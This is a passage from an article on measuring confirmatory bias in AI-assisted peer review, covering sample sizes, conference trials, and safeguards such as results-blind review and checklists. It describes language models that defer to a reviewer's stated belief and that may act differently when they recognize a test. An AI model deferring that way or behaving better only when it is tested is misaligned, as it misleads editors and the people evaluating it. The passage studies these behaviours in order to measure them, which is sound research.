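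In the worked example, 43 different papers for each of the four combinations with a stated view would give 80% power to detect the 21 points of deference. The margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so the 4-point effect of result direction could easily be chance. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly 1,200 papers per combination. A test of this size can therefore detect strong deference, but it can't rule out that the model has a leaning of its own.

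Matched papers reduce these numbers. Some errors are easy and some are hard, and with different papers in each group, one group may get more of the easy ones by luck. When the model reviews both versions of every paper, an easy error counts as found in both and a hard one as missed in both, so neither affects the gap. Only the papers where the model finds the error in one version and misses it in the other provide information about bias. If *s* is the share of such papers and *g* is the gap, the number of papers needed is roughly:

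7.85 × (*s* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

Suppose the model finds the error only in the negative version for 15% of papers and only in the positive version for 5%. Then *s* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.10, and the test needs about 150 papers in all. With different papers in each group, the test would need 770. Running 150 papers through all six combinations twice takes 1,800 reviews, which would cost about $104 at Leysen's average price.

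### Why repeated runs don't count as new papers

A model can give the same manuscript different scores from one run to the next. In a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews, the steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers (reported in Voss, 2026, *56.5% Score Drift*). Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and Leysen and colleagues averaged two runs for each version. Without repeated runs, testers can't tell how much of the score difference between two versions is due to noise.

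But further runs on the same paper don't show how the model would treat a different one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 24 flawed systems for predicting patients' outcomes, three times each, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. The three runs on each system always agreed, so the researchers had 24 independent results, which gave a 95% interval for the detection rate of 80% to 99%. Mistakenly counting all 72 runs as separate cases would have narrowed the interval to about 88% to 99%.

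If each paper has *k* runs with a correlation of *r* between them, the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. With three runs per paper and a correlation of 0.5, 72 runs are equivalent to 36 independent ones. A simpler and safer practice is to average the runs for each version and then treat the paper as the unit of analysis, as Leysen and colleagues did. If an analysis of 20 papers reports a sample size in the thousands, its authors have probably counted runs. A hundred rewordings of one homework study also shouldn't be counted as a hundred papers.

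### When the scores hide the bias

Many models use only a small part of the rating scale. Given a statement that the authors had used no AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of Leysen's papers as a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only 7% of them such a rating. When nearly every paper gets the same score, rounding can hide a real shift, as it largely did with Ministral 8B's preference for highly ranked universities. Many ties between versions suggest this problem, and testers can then average more runs or, where the software provides them, use the probabilities of the possible scores.

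Leysen and colleagues show how much the choice of score can matter. They simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer made the decisions and a single accepted paper disclosed that an AI agent had done much of the research. On ordinary ratings, the statistically significant penalties for disclosure caused 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers to be rejected than a fresh review alone would have. One of the reviewers, Jev, is a model that returns a probability for every rating on the form. On Jev's probability-weighted average, which separates papers much more finely, the increase was 77 points.

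An average can also hide opposite effects. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) describes edits that mostly lowered the scores of papers a model had rated highly and often raised the scores of papers it had rated poorly. A bias against unwelcome results might likewise affect only strong or only weak papers, so testers should measure the gap in each group. They should use one set of runs to sort the papers and another to measure the gap. Otherwise, papers that scored high by luck will tend to score lower when rescored, even if nothing has changed.

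### When another model marks the reviews

Reading 1,800 reviews for one error is tedious, so researchers often give the job to a second model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used three models from different companies to decide whether each review had caught each error. All three agreed in 93.5% of cases. They could still be wrong when they agree, since models can share a mistake, and the researchers compared the results with a human's judgment on only one paper.

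In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) raises this objection to the study by King and Worthington, who used ChatGPT to compare human reviews with Claude's. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but Li doubts that editors who hadn't studied the papers closely could judge the reviews' scientific depth.

The greatest danger in a test of bias is a judge that marks some combinations more generously than others. Suppose a model finds the error in half the papers whatever the result, but the judge also gives credit for a vague complaint in a tenth of the remaining reviews when the paper contradicts the reviewer's view. The measured detection rate would be 55% for those papers and 50% for the others, which would look like 5 points of deference. Testers can reduce the risk by giving the judge only the objections and a description of the error,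 with the result and the reviewer's remark removed. People should then mark a sample from every combination without knowing which combination each review came from. If the judge makes more mistakes in some combinations than in others, its counts can't support a conclusion about bias.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model that identifies a manuscript as a test may review it more carefully than a real submission, or avoid the bias being measured. An absurd error, a missing bibliography or an oddly explicit statement of belief could all reveal the test. If the review, or any reasoning the model displays, mentions an experiment, that is an obvious sign that the model has identified the test. After the reviews are complete, testers can also ask the model in new sessions whether each manuscript looks real and what its purpose might be. If the gap is much smaller for the manuscripts that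 the model flags as suspicious, the measured bias is probably too low. The model's answers may be unreliable, so realistic manuscripts are the better protection.

Spotting a planted mistake is also only part of reviewing. Li accepts that AI is good at finding errors but thinks such tests have little in common with typical review in the life sciences. A model could catch the faulty analysis equally often in both versions of the homework study and still rate the one with the unwelcome result as unimportant. This is one reason to record the model's scores and recommendation as well as whether it caught the error.

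### When low bias means low detection

The detection rate for each combination should appear next to the gap, because a model that misses nearly every error will also show almost no gap. A model that finds the error in 3% of papers in every combination has no measurable deference and no preference between results. The model in the worked example is clearly biased, yet it finds 40% of the errors even in its worst combination. An editor who compared the two by gap alone would choose the less useful one.

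A model can also have the opposite fault and complain about everything. If it lists thirty problems with every paper, it may include the planted error by luck, and the gap will again be small. To catch this, testers need copies of both versions without the planted error, so they can count how often the model reports it anyway. They can also have people check a sample of the model's other objections. In *PRISM*, the system that found the most real flaws invented about 3.6% of the flaws it listed, and another invented about 16.2%. People make unfounded criticisms too. Liu and colleagues used a model to check human reviews from a 2021 conference, and estimate that the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms.

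## Running a trial with reviewers who use the model

An editor can't learn how biased the finished reviews will be by testing the model alone, because reviewers decide what to do with the model's answers. One reviewer may ignore a slanted assessment. Another may get ten fair criticisms of each of two papers from an impartial model, then use all ten against the paper whose findings they dislike and only two against the one whose findings they like.

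*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compares reviews by a model working alone with reviews by people using models. GPT-4o alone reviewed 540 papers from ICLR 2025. For papers that showed little sign of AI writing, its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human reviewers' on a ten-point scale. Among the real ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews of such papers, those with signs of AI help gave scores only 0.24 points higher than other reviews of the same paper. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have lowered the model's scores, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to expand their own criticisms.

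GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 papers and recommended accepting 44, although the conference had accepted 107. Yet area chairs whose meta-reviews showed signs of AI help had about 24% higher odds of accepting a paper than other chairs did, given similar scores. Chairs chose whether to use a model, so generous chairs may simply have used one more often. Still, someone who had tested only the model would have expected AI help to make decisions harsher.

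### What happened at three conferences

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of feedback on finished reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented on any vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, or unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

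Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Changes in the average score did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither did acceptance rates, which were 32.3% for papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% for the others.

The tool didn't receive the reviewers' scores, but a reviewer's opinion is usually clear from their list of strengths and weaknesses. Most of the tool's comments asked reviewers to make a criticism more specific, which could strengthen a prejudiced objection as much as a fair one. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. In one published example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool replied that the paper already seemed to report results for Llama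 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new request may have been sensible, but a reviewer determined to find a gap could also have made it.

The average score can't distinguish these possibilities. Feedback might have led some reviewers to strengthen their case against a finding they disliked and lower their scores, while others found more to praise in a finding they liked and raised their scores. The trial didn't record what reviewers believed, so the researchers couldn't look for this pattern.

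At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomized reviewers as well as papers. Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, they assigned 1,008 to the ban on language models and 912 to the permissive policy. They compared scores within the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Scores under the permissive policy were 0.002 points higher on the six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviewers' confidence was also nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were longer by 199 characters, or about two sentences.

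Opposite shifts could cancel out even within one paper, for example if using a model raised scores by half a point among reviewers who expected the finding and lowered them by half a point among an equal number who doubted it.

The shifts wouldn't cancel completely if most reviewers and most papers favored the same view. Suppose that 80% of reviewers held the prevailing view and 80% of papers supported it. Then the paper would match the reviewer's belief in 68% of reviews, and the same half-point shifts would raise the average score by 0.18 points. That is outside Kim and colleagues' interval, so their result is some evidence against shifts that large in such a one-sided field, provided that the policy changed most reviewers' behavior.

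The policy may not have changed model use much. In a sample of reviews from the randomized reviewers, Pangram's software classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If the policy affected scores only by changing whether people used a model, the effect on those who changed is the overall difference in scores divided by their share. With a share of 13%, the data are compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction. The rates of use that reviewers reported in the survey differed by 69 percentage points, which would narrow the range to about a tenth of a point either way. The permissive policy also didn't allow reviewers to ask a model for criticism, so the trial wasn't designed to test the use most likely to pass on a reviewer's opinion.

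AAAI-26 gave committee members an AI review that they hadn't asked for. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which checked correctness, evaluation and other qualities in separate stages. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. In a survey, committee members agreed in 13.8% of responses that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and disagreed in 55.6%.

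This is weak evidence that the AI reviews had little influence. The survey drew only about 1,400 responses about the AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000, and people may not notice what influences them. A reviewer who already disliked a paper could also find three more objections in the AI review, become surer of their view, and truthfully report that it hadn't changed. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

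### Higher scores in reviews written with a model

Most other evidence comes from reviewers who chose whether to use a model. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran detection software on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of them with AI help. These reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper (interval 0.08 to 0.19).

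The researchers also matched papers that had one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none and whose other scores were identical. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Near the acceptance threshold, the difference was 4.9 points.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as the cause of the higher scores, but people who use a model may be more generous reviewers anyway. Even if the model caused all of the average increase, that figure wouldn't show its effect on confirmatory bias. Papers that matched reviewers' beliefs and papers that contradicted them might each have gained 0.14 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Or, if the two kinds were equally common, one might have gained 0.28 points and the other nothing.

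Sharma and colleagues found another way such data can mislead. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. They made up 6.2% of papers that a separate human reviewer had scored 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. As a result, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favor AI-assisted papers, raising their scores by 0.38 points more than those of other papers. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant.

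The same thing could happen in a study of beliefs. If papers that contradict the prevailing view tended to be weaker, a model that was lenient toward all weak papers would seem to make reviewers more open-minded.

### First impressions and first speakers

Two randomized trials tested how easily reviewers change their minds, though neither involved a language model. The first, *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024), tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. In it, 108 computer science researchers reviewed a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure. Half saw the animation. The others saw only its first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After submitting their reviews, they were told that the figure had failed to load, shown the full animation, and allowed to revise their scores.

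The group with the frozen figure first gave the paper an average score of 5.52 out of 10, then raised it to 5.91. The group that saw the animation from the start gave it 6.04. The difference between 5.91 and 6.04 wasn't statistically significant, so the trial found no clear evidence of anchoring, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the result holds, reviewers who form an opinion before consulting a model can still revise it.

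But these reviewers had no reason to defend their first scores, since they could blame the frozen figure and the paper didn't test anything they were known to believe. In a real dispute, a reviewer who welcomed the weak result might resist the correction, while one who had hoped for a strong result might overreact to it. The average revised score could then match the control group's even though neither reviewer responded fairly.

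The second trial, reported in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023), tested for herding, in which people follow whoever speaks first. It used 1,544 borderline ICML 2020 papers whose reviewers disagreed. For about half, the researchers asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion, and for the rest, the reviewer with the lowest. Many reviewers complied, so the opening speakers' opinions differed considerably between the groups.

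| Measure (scores from 1 to 6) | Asked the most positive reviewer to start | Asked the most negative reviewer to start |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker's average score before discussion | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the first speaker's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in the average of all reviewers' scores | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the standard deviation of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

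Herding should have led to more acceptances when a positive reviewer spoke first. The acceptance rate was slightly lower, and the difference could easily be chance. The trial also shows that opposite changes in scores can cancel out in real reviews. The average score barely moved, but the standard deviation fell, which means that reviewers moved toward each other, though someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the discussions changed nobody's mind.

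The result may not apply to a model that reviewers consult before writing their reviews. Everyone in this trial had written a review before the discussion began, so the first speaker couldn't shape their initial opinion. Reviewers might also follow a first speaker who shares their belief about a hypothesis and resist one who doesn't. Those reactions could cancel out when averaged over many papers and look like no herding.

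### The missing trial

None of these studies recorded what reviewers believed about a paper's hypothesis before they read it. A trial that did so could measure the amplification ratio directly, using the matched manuscripts from the model-only test.

A few weeks before the reviews, researchers would ask each reviewer to estimate the probability that each of perhaps a dozen hypotheses is true. One would be that homework helps children learn, and the others would keep reviewers from guessing which one mattered. Asking this early would prevent the manuscript or the model from influencing the answers. The researchers would need both reviewers who believe the homework claim and reviewers who doubt it, as Koehler had with parapsychologists and skeptics. They would then randomly assign each group's reviewers to the positive or negative version of the homework study, with the same planted error in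 both.

They would also randomly assign reviewers to one of three groups. To keep everything else equal, every reviewer would first read the manuscript, give it a provisional score and write a few sentences about it. The first group would then reread the paper without help. The second would receive an assessment from a model given only the manuscript. The third would receive an assessment from the same model, given the manuscript and the reviewer's provisional score, comments and earlier estimate about homework. Everyone would then write a full review and give a final score.

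The provisional score would let the researchers estimate how much weight reviewers give the model. If a reviewer starts at 2, the model's assessment implies a 4, and the final score is 3, the weight is about one half. Rereading alone might also change a score, and the researchers could measure that change in the group without help. But writing down an opinion first may make reviewers more independent than usual, so the results might not apply to those who consult the model before reading the paper.

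Reviewers given a model's assessment would get a single report and could not reply, because a conversation would soon reveal their views to the model meant to work without them. This makes the trial less realistic, but a later one could allow conversation. The two models' reports should also be about the same length, in case reviewers find a longer report more convincing.

The hardest part may be keeping the control group from using a model, as 22.5% of surveyed reviewers did despite ICML's ban. Liu and colleagues held a 30-minute video call with each participant, which would make secret use harder but is too short for reviewing a full manuscript. Researchers should analyze all reviewers in their assigned groups, including those who ignored the model's help. Thakkar and colleagues did this when they kept reviews that had needed no feedback in the feedback group. Dropping reviewers who ignored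 the model would leave only the most receptive ones to compare with a control group that still included every kind of reviewer.

The main measures would be the methodology score, the recommendation, whether the reviewer found the planted error, and the reviewer's confidence. Confidence is most informative when considered together with whether the reviewer found the error. If using the model makes reviewers more confident but no better at finding the error, they may be mistaking the model's agreement for independent support.

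Suppose the trial produced these invented scores on a six-point scale.

| Type of help | Result matches belief | Result contradicts belief | Average | Gap | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 1.20 | – |
| Model that doesn't see the reviewer's view | 3.40 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Model that sees the reviewer's view | 3.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

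One kind of help reduced the bias by a third and the other increased it by a quarter, but the averages would show no effect from either. If each column contains equal numbers of believers and doubters, a general preference for positive results cancels out of the gap, leaving confirmatory bias.

The trial would have to be large because comparing two gaps involves four uncertain averages instead of two. In the herding trial, reviewers' initial scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With that much variation, detecting a half-point change in the gap with 80% power takes about 158 reviews for each of the six combinations of help and match, or roughly 950 in all. Detecting a quarter-point change takes four times as many. Each person could review several papers on different topics, but reviews by the same person aren't fully independent.

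With 950 reviews, the 0.7-point difference between the two models in the example would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.001). The reduction from 1.2 to 0.8 would be barely significant (*p* ≈ 0.03), and the increase from 1.2 to 1.5 would not be significant (*p* ≈ 0.09). With a trial of this size, it would therefore be easier to determine whether to show the model the reviewer's view than whether using the model makes reviewers more biased.

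A conference could run a less controlled version on real submissions. Reviewers would state what they expected a study to find before seeing its results, and the conference would randomly assign the type of help. Researchers could then compare reviews of the same paper by people who had and hadn't expected its finding, so differences in quality between papers couldn't explain any gap between the reviews. Adding one question about expectations would have made the ICML trial a rough version of this. Researchers can't randomize beliefs, however, so if reviewers who expect a finding also know the subject better, some of the gap may come from their expertise.

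### Consent and deception

Reviewers who knew that a trial was measuring their bias would probably be more careful than usual, so the researchers would have to hide at least part of the trial from them. Stelmakh and colleagues told reviewers nothing about their experiment until the review process was over, then explained it to everyone. Their university's ethics board waived the requirement for consent. The team argued that discussion chairs already choose the first speaker in different ways, so the trial was no more unfair to papers than the normal process. That argument would be much weaker if researchers gave reviewers a new tool because they suspected it might strengthen the reviewers' prejudices.

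Liu and colleagues obtained consent but gave a false reason for the study, telling participants that it examined how animations and other new media affect reviews. At the end, they asked whether anyone suspected deception, explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data. Nobody had identified the purpose, and nobody withdrew. The missing trial could involve less deception. Researchers could truthfully describe it as a study of AI tools in peer review and say that they would explain some details later. They should also tell participants that the manuscript may be invented. Mahoney gave his reviewers no such warning, and some were angry about it.

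Using invented papers protects authors, who have the most to lose in a trial on real submissions. ICML let authors bar reviewers from using language models on their papers, and they did so for 29.4% of papers in the main track. A trial on real papers could offer the same choice, but its results might not apply to papers whose authors refused.

The debriefing needs to explain the experiment to reviewers and correct any false findings they read. A reviewer who read that homework lowers test scores may remember the finding long after forgetting where it came from. The debriefing should also tell reviewers whether the model had been given their opinion, since some will have taken its agreement as confirmation.

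### Can ratings of review quality reveal bias?

Many studies judge AI help by asking people or other models to rate the resulting reviews. In October 2026, King and Worthington reported one such study, using 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve drafts before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without being told which were human. It ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect compared. According to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

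Li doubts the editors' judgment and also objects that AI systems think alike. King and Worthington had tried to guard against that problem by using a judge from a different company and testing human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Li's broader complaint is that no study has tested AI reviews in an ordinary journal process, where authors must answer every point. Li has seen a model produce more than 30 points about a single paper. Even at AAAI-26, authors didn't have to answer the AI review point by point.

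Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. These studies tested different models in different fields, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

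Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. Confirmatory bias affects advice on improving a paper too, but it does the most damage when a reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Such recommendations weren't the main purpose of the Harvard service's reviews, and the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal.

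Ratings of reviews have biases too. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, padded ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 with repeated instructions and text copied from the papers' abstracts. This roughly tripled the reviews' length without adding information. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either a padded review or an original. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73.

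Several of the apparent improvements may therefore be partly due to longer reviews. In the ICLR trial, two researchers preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases without knowing which version was which, but reviewers who revised had added 80 words on average. The researchers had also picked cases where the reviewer adopted most of the feedback. Kim and colleagues compared papers under the two ICML policies and found that area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length halved the difference.

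Authors' ratings of reviews also depend on the verdict. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews recommending acceptance of their paper and 3.24 to reviews recommending rejection. Authors still preferred the favorable reviews when the researchers compared reviews that other people had rated about equally. This preference could have affected the AAAI-26 survey, because the AI reviews made no recommendations and so never recommended rejection. Respondents to that survey rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, and authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

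Even perfectly fair ratings would provide little evidence of confirmatory bias. A rater who sees one review of one paper can judge whether its criticisms are accurate, specific and useful, but can't tell whether the reviewer would have made them if the result had gone the other way. The harshest reviews of Mahoney's contrary paper might have been rated highly for catching a real error that most reviewers of the supportive paper didn't mention. A rater who shares the reviewer's belief may also find a slanted review especially convincing.

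Ratings would be more useful inside the missing trial, where researchers would have reviews of both versions from reviewers on both sides. Raters could judge each criticism without knowing the paper's result or the reviewer's belief. If reviewers made more criticisms of unwelcome papers but a smaller share of those criticisms were valid, they were probably stretching to find fault. The researchers could also remove the score from each finished review and ask editors to make a decision from the text. A model might leave reviewers' scores unchanged but make their objections to unwelcome papers more persuasive, and the editors' decisions would show that bias.

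## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A safeguard against confirmatory bias should narrow the gap between reviews of papers that support reviewers' beliefs and reviews of papers that contradict them, without making reviewers worse at telling good work from bad. Researchers have tested a few safeguards on human reviewers and many more in other settings, but the tests rarely involved a language model and almost never recorded what reviewers believed. Editors therefore have to choose a safeguard partly by reasoning about how it could help, and then measure whether it does.

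| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Evidence from peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Model assesses the paper before seeing the reviewer's view | Deference to the reviewer | None directly |
| Reviewer records a judgment before seeing the model's | Reviewer adopting the model's view | One trial of anchoring, without a model |
| Results-blind review | Judging methods by the result | One small randomized comparison, plus pilots |
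| Checklist | Searching harder for flaws in unwelcome papers | Simulations and a ranking test with 20 people |
| Quotation for every criticism | Invented criticisms | Some tools require it, but its effect on bias is unknown |
| Considering the opposite result, or the case for and against | One-sided reasoning | None; borrowed from psychology |
| No score change without new evidence | Deference to the author's reply | Researchers have measured the problem but not the remedy |

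### Who sees what first

A model that assesses a paper before it receives the reviewer's opinion cannot defer to that opinion. In the formula for the amplification ratio, this makes *d*, the share of the reviewer's gap that the model copies, zero for that assessment. A trial would still have to show that reviewers make good use of the assessment. The closest evidence is Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which people did best when they saw examples chosen without regard to their own guess.

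The journal should save the first assessment, because a reviewer can keep arguing until the model agrees and then rely on its last answer. This is easiest if the journal runs the model itself, which takes staff time and money. Neither step reduces bias from the author's framing or from the model itself.

To check this safeguard, testers can enter different reviewers' opinions through the journal's own software and compare the model's first assessments. These should differ only by random variation, whatever result the reviewer expects. If they differ by more than that, the opinion is reaching the model too early, perhaps through a memory feature or a field on the review form.

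The reviewer should also record a provisional score, with a few reasons, before opening the model's assessment. Without that record, nobody can tell how much the model changed the reviewer's mind. Writing a score down could make reviewers reluctant to revise it, but the frozen-figure trial showed no clear sign of this, at least among reviewers with no belief to defend. The step takes a few minutes, and a reviewer can get around it by typing a placeholder or consulting another model first.

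The journal can also use the record to check for bias routinely. If reviewers say what they expect a study to find before they see its results, the journal can measure the score gap between papers that match their expectations and papers that don't. A wider gap in final scores than in provisional ones is a warning, though rereading the paper could also have caused it.

### Results-blind review and registered reports

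In results-blind review, reviewers judge a finished study's question and methods before they see its findings. For a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers carry out the study, and the journal then commits to publishing whatever the researchers find. In both formats, neither the reviewer nor the model can judge the methods by the result, because neither has seen it.

In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers who saw only the introduction and methods recommended the paper about as favorably as those who saw supportive results, and far more favorably than those who saw contrary results. The groups were small, but reviewers were assigned to them at random. The comparison suggests that the paper with contrary results would have received much more favorable recommendations if reviewers had committed to a judgment before seeing the results.

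Chopra and colleagues also argue for reviewing studies before the results are known. In their experiment, the penalty for null results was larger when the descriptions gave *p*-values instead of standard errors. A journal that still shows reviewers the results could therefore make a much smaller change and ask authors to report standard errors.

Evidence from published registered reports is plentiful but less direct. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues' *An Excess of Positive Results* found positive results less than half as often in registered reports as in standard papers. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller difference in sport and exercise science. Registered reports supported 54% of all their hypotheses, compared with 79% in standard articles. For first hypotheses alone, the figures were 70%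 and 86%, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.095). The first-hypothesis figures are safer to rely on because the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports came from only ten papers.

These differences may have several causes. Fixing the analysis in advance makes it harder for authors to search their data for a positive result, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Nobody recorded what the reviewers believed, so the figures are more relevant to selective reporting and positive-outcome bias than to confirmatory bias.

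The registered report format doesn't seem to lower quality. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable articles. On average, registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, although the advantage in novelty was slight and uncertain. Papers couldn't be randomly assigned to the format, so better teams may simply have chosen it.

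Journals can borrow that study's procedure. Raters scored eight criteria after reading the introduction and methods, then seven more after reading the results and discussion. They saw the title and abstract last. The study didn't test whether this order reduces bias, but a journal could use it to make the methods score final before anyone reads the findings.

Pilots have shown drawbacks of results-blind review. In 2015 the journal *Comparative Political Studies* invited papers without results, and accepted three of 19. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), who edited the resulting issue, report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that reviewers concentrated on theory and on whether the question mattered, and had little patience for long lists of vague hypotheses. But the pilot had no comparison group. Scholars who use qualitative methods stayed away, and nearly all the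 submissions were experiments or statistical comparisons across cases.

*BMC Psychology* had planned a stronger test. According to Grant, in *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts*, the journal intended to try results-free review on ten manuscripts and then randomly assign consenting authors to either results-free or ordinary review. Button, Clark and colleagues reported early on, in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review vs Standard*, that authors had agreed to take part for 14 of the first 50 articles. First decisions took 46 days on average, compared with 82 for ordinary submissions, but only six papers had reached that stage. *BMC Psychology* closed the trial in 2020 and went back to its usual process. Its account of the trial does not compare the two kinds of review.

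This format is hardest to apply to papers whose value depends on the result. Findley and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who never believed that sunspots influence social movements and would see little point in publishing a study that found no link. A study that did find one might be important. Null results are also harder to interpret, because they can mean either that the theory is false or that a small sample or noisy measurement hid a real effect. The journal can accept a study in principle if either answer would be worth knowing. If only one would, reviewers can still give the methods a final score before seeing the result and judge importance afterward.

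Bias can return when reviewers see the full paper. At *BMC Psychology*, reviewers could reverse an acceptance only if the results or discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without justification. A reviewer who dislikes a finding may be quicker to see an unjustified departure. A journal should compare how often reviewers try to reverse acceptances of papers with welcome and unwelcome findings. If the rates are similar, the safeguard is probably working.

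Results are easier to hide from a model than from a person. The model can assess the methods from a copy without results, then assess the complete paper in a separate session. If it scores the methods lower the second time, either the results have exposed a real flaw, as Mahoney's table of 12 children did, or the finding has affected the score. An editor can look for a flaw. This use of a model is an untested proposal, and it fails if the title or hypothesis reveals the result. Staff can check for such leaks by removing the results from both versions of some matched manuscripts and confirming that the files are then identical.

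### Fixed criteria and checklists

Reviewers can miss flaws in papers they like because they stop looking. With a checklist, reviewers or the models assisting them apply the same questions to every paper. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues built one from past conference reviews. They split the reviews into claims, kept those that could be checked by reading the paper, and grouped them into about 100 questions, such as whether a study compares its method with adequate alternatives.

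The researchers tested it mainly on simulated reviewers. Each "unaided" reviewer was a language model told to concentrate on one group of issues, much as a busy specialist might. They used the average score from nearly 50 such reviewers as the target and measured how far smaller committees' scores were from it. The errors below are squared, so large errors count more.

| Simulated committee, 30 NeurIPS papers | No checklist | Conference's official checklist | Learned checklist |
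|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Four reviewers | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For a committee of three, the learned checklist reduced the error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. For a single reviewer, the conference's existing checklist achieved most of that improvement. The learned checklist's advantage also shrinks in larger committees. Random differences between reviewers average out as a committee grows, but a checklist that draws everyone's attention away from the same issue shifts all their scores together. Committees without a checklist did as well as those with the learned one at about ten reviewers on NeurIPS papers and five on ICLR papers.

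Twenty people then each ranked two sets of three papers, one set with a checklist that a model had filled in and one without. They put 22% of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist, compared with 48% without it. This is encouraging, but there were only six papers, and ranking three papers is much simpler than reviewing one.

The study didn't test confirmatory bias, and its measure of error could penalize a checklist that corrects this bias, because it treats the average judgment of unaided reviewers as the right answer. Suppose a paper deserves a 6, but most reviewers dislike its finding and their average is 5. A checklist that led everyone to give it a 6 would add a squared error of 1, more than a single unaided reviewer's average error of 0.82. A journal should therefore judge a checklist by whether reviewers find the same planted error equally often in matched manuscripts, and by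 whether the gap between their recommendations for those manuscripts shrinks.

The recommendations need their own check because scores can depend on things that reviewers don't mention. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used models to investigate why some papers scored higher than others at 46 conferences. Storytelling and a paper's connections to other work helped explain the scores, but reviewers rarely discussed them in their comments. A reviewer could likewise answer every question on a checklist fairly and still lower the overall score because of the paper's finding.

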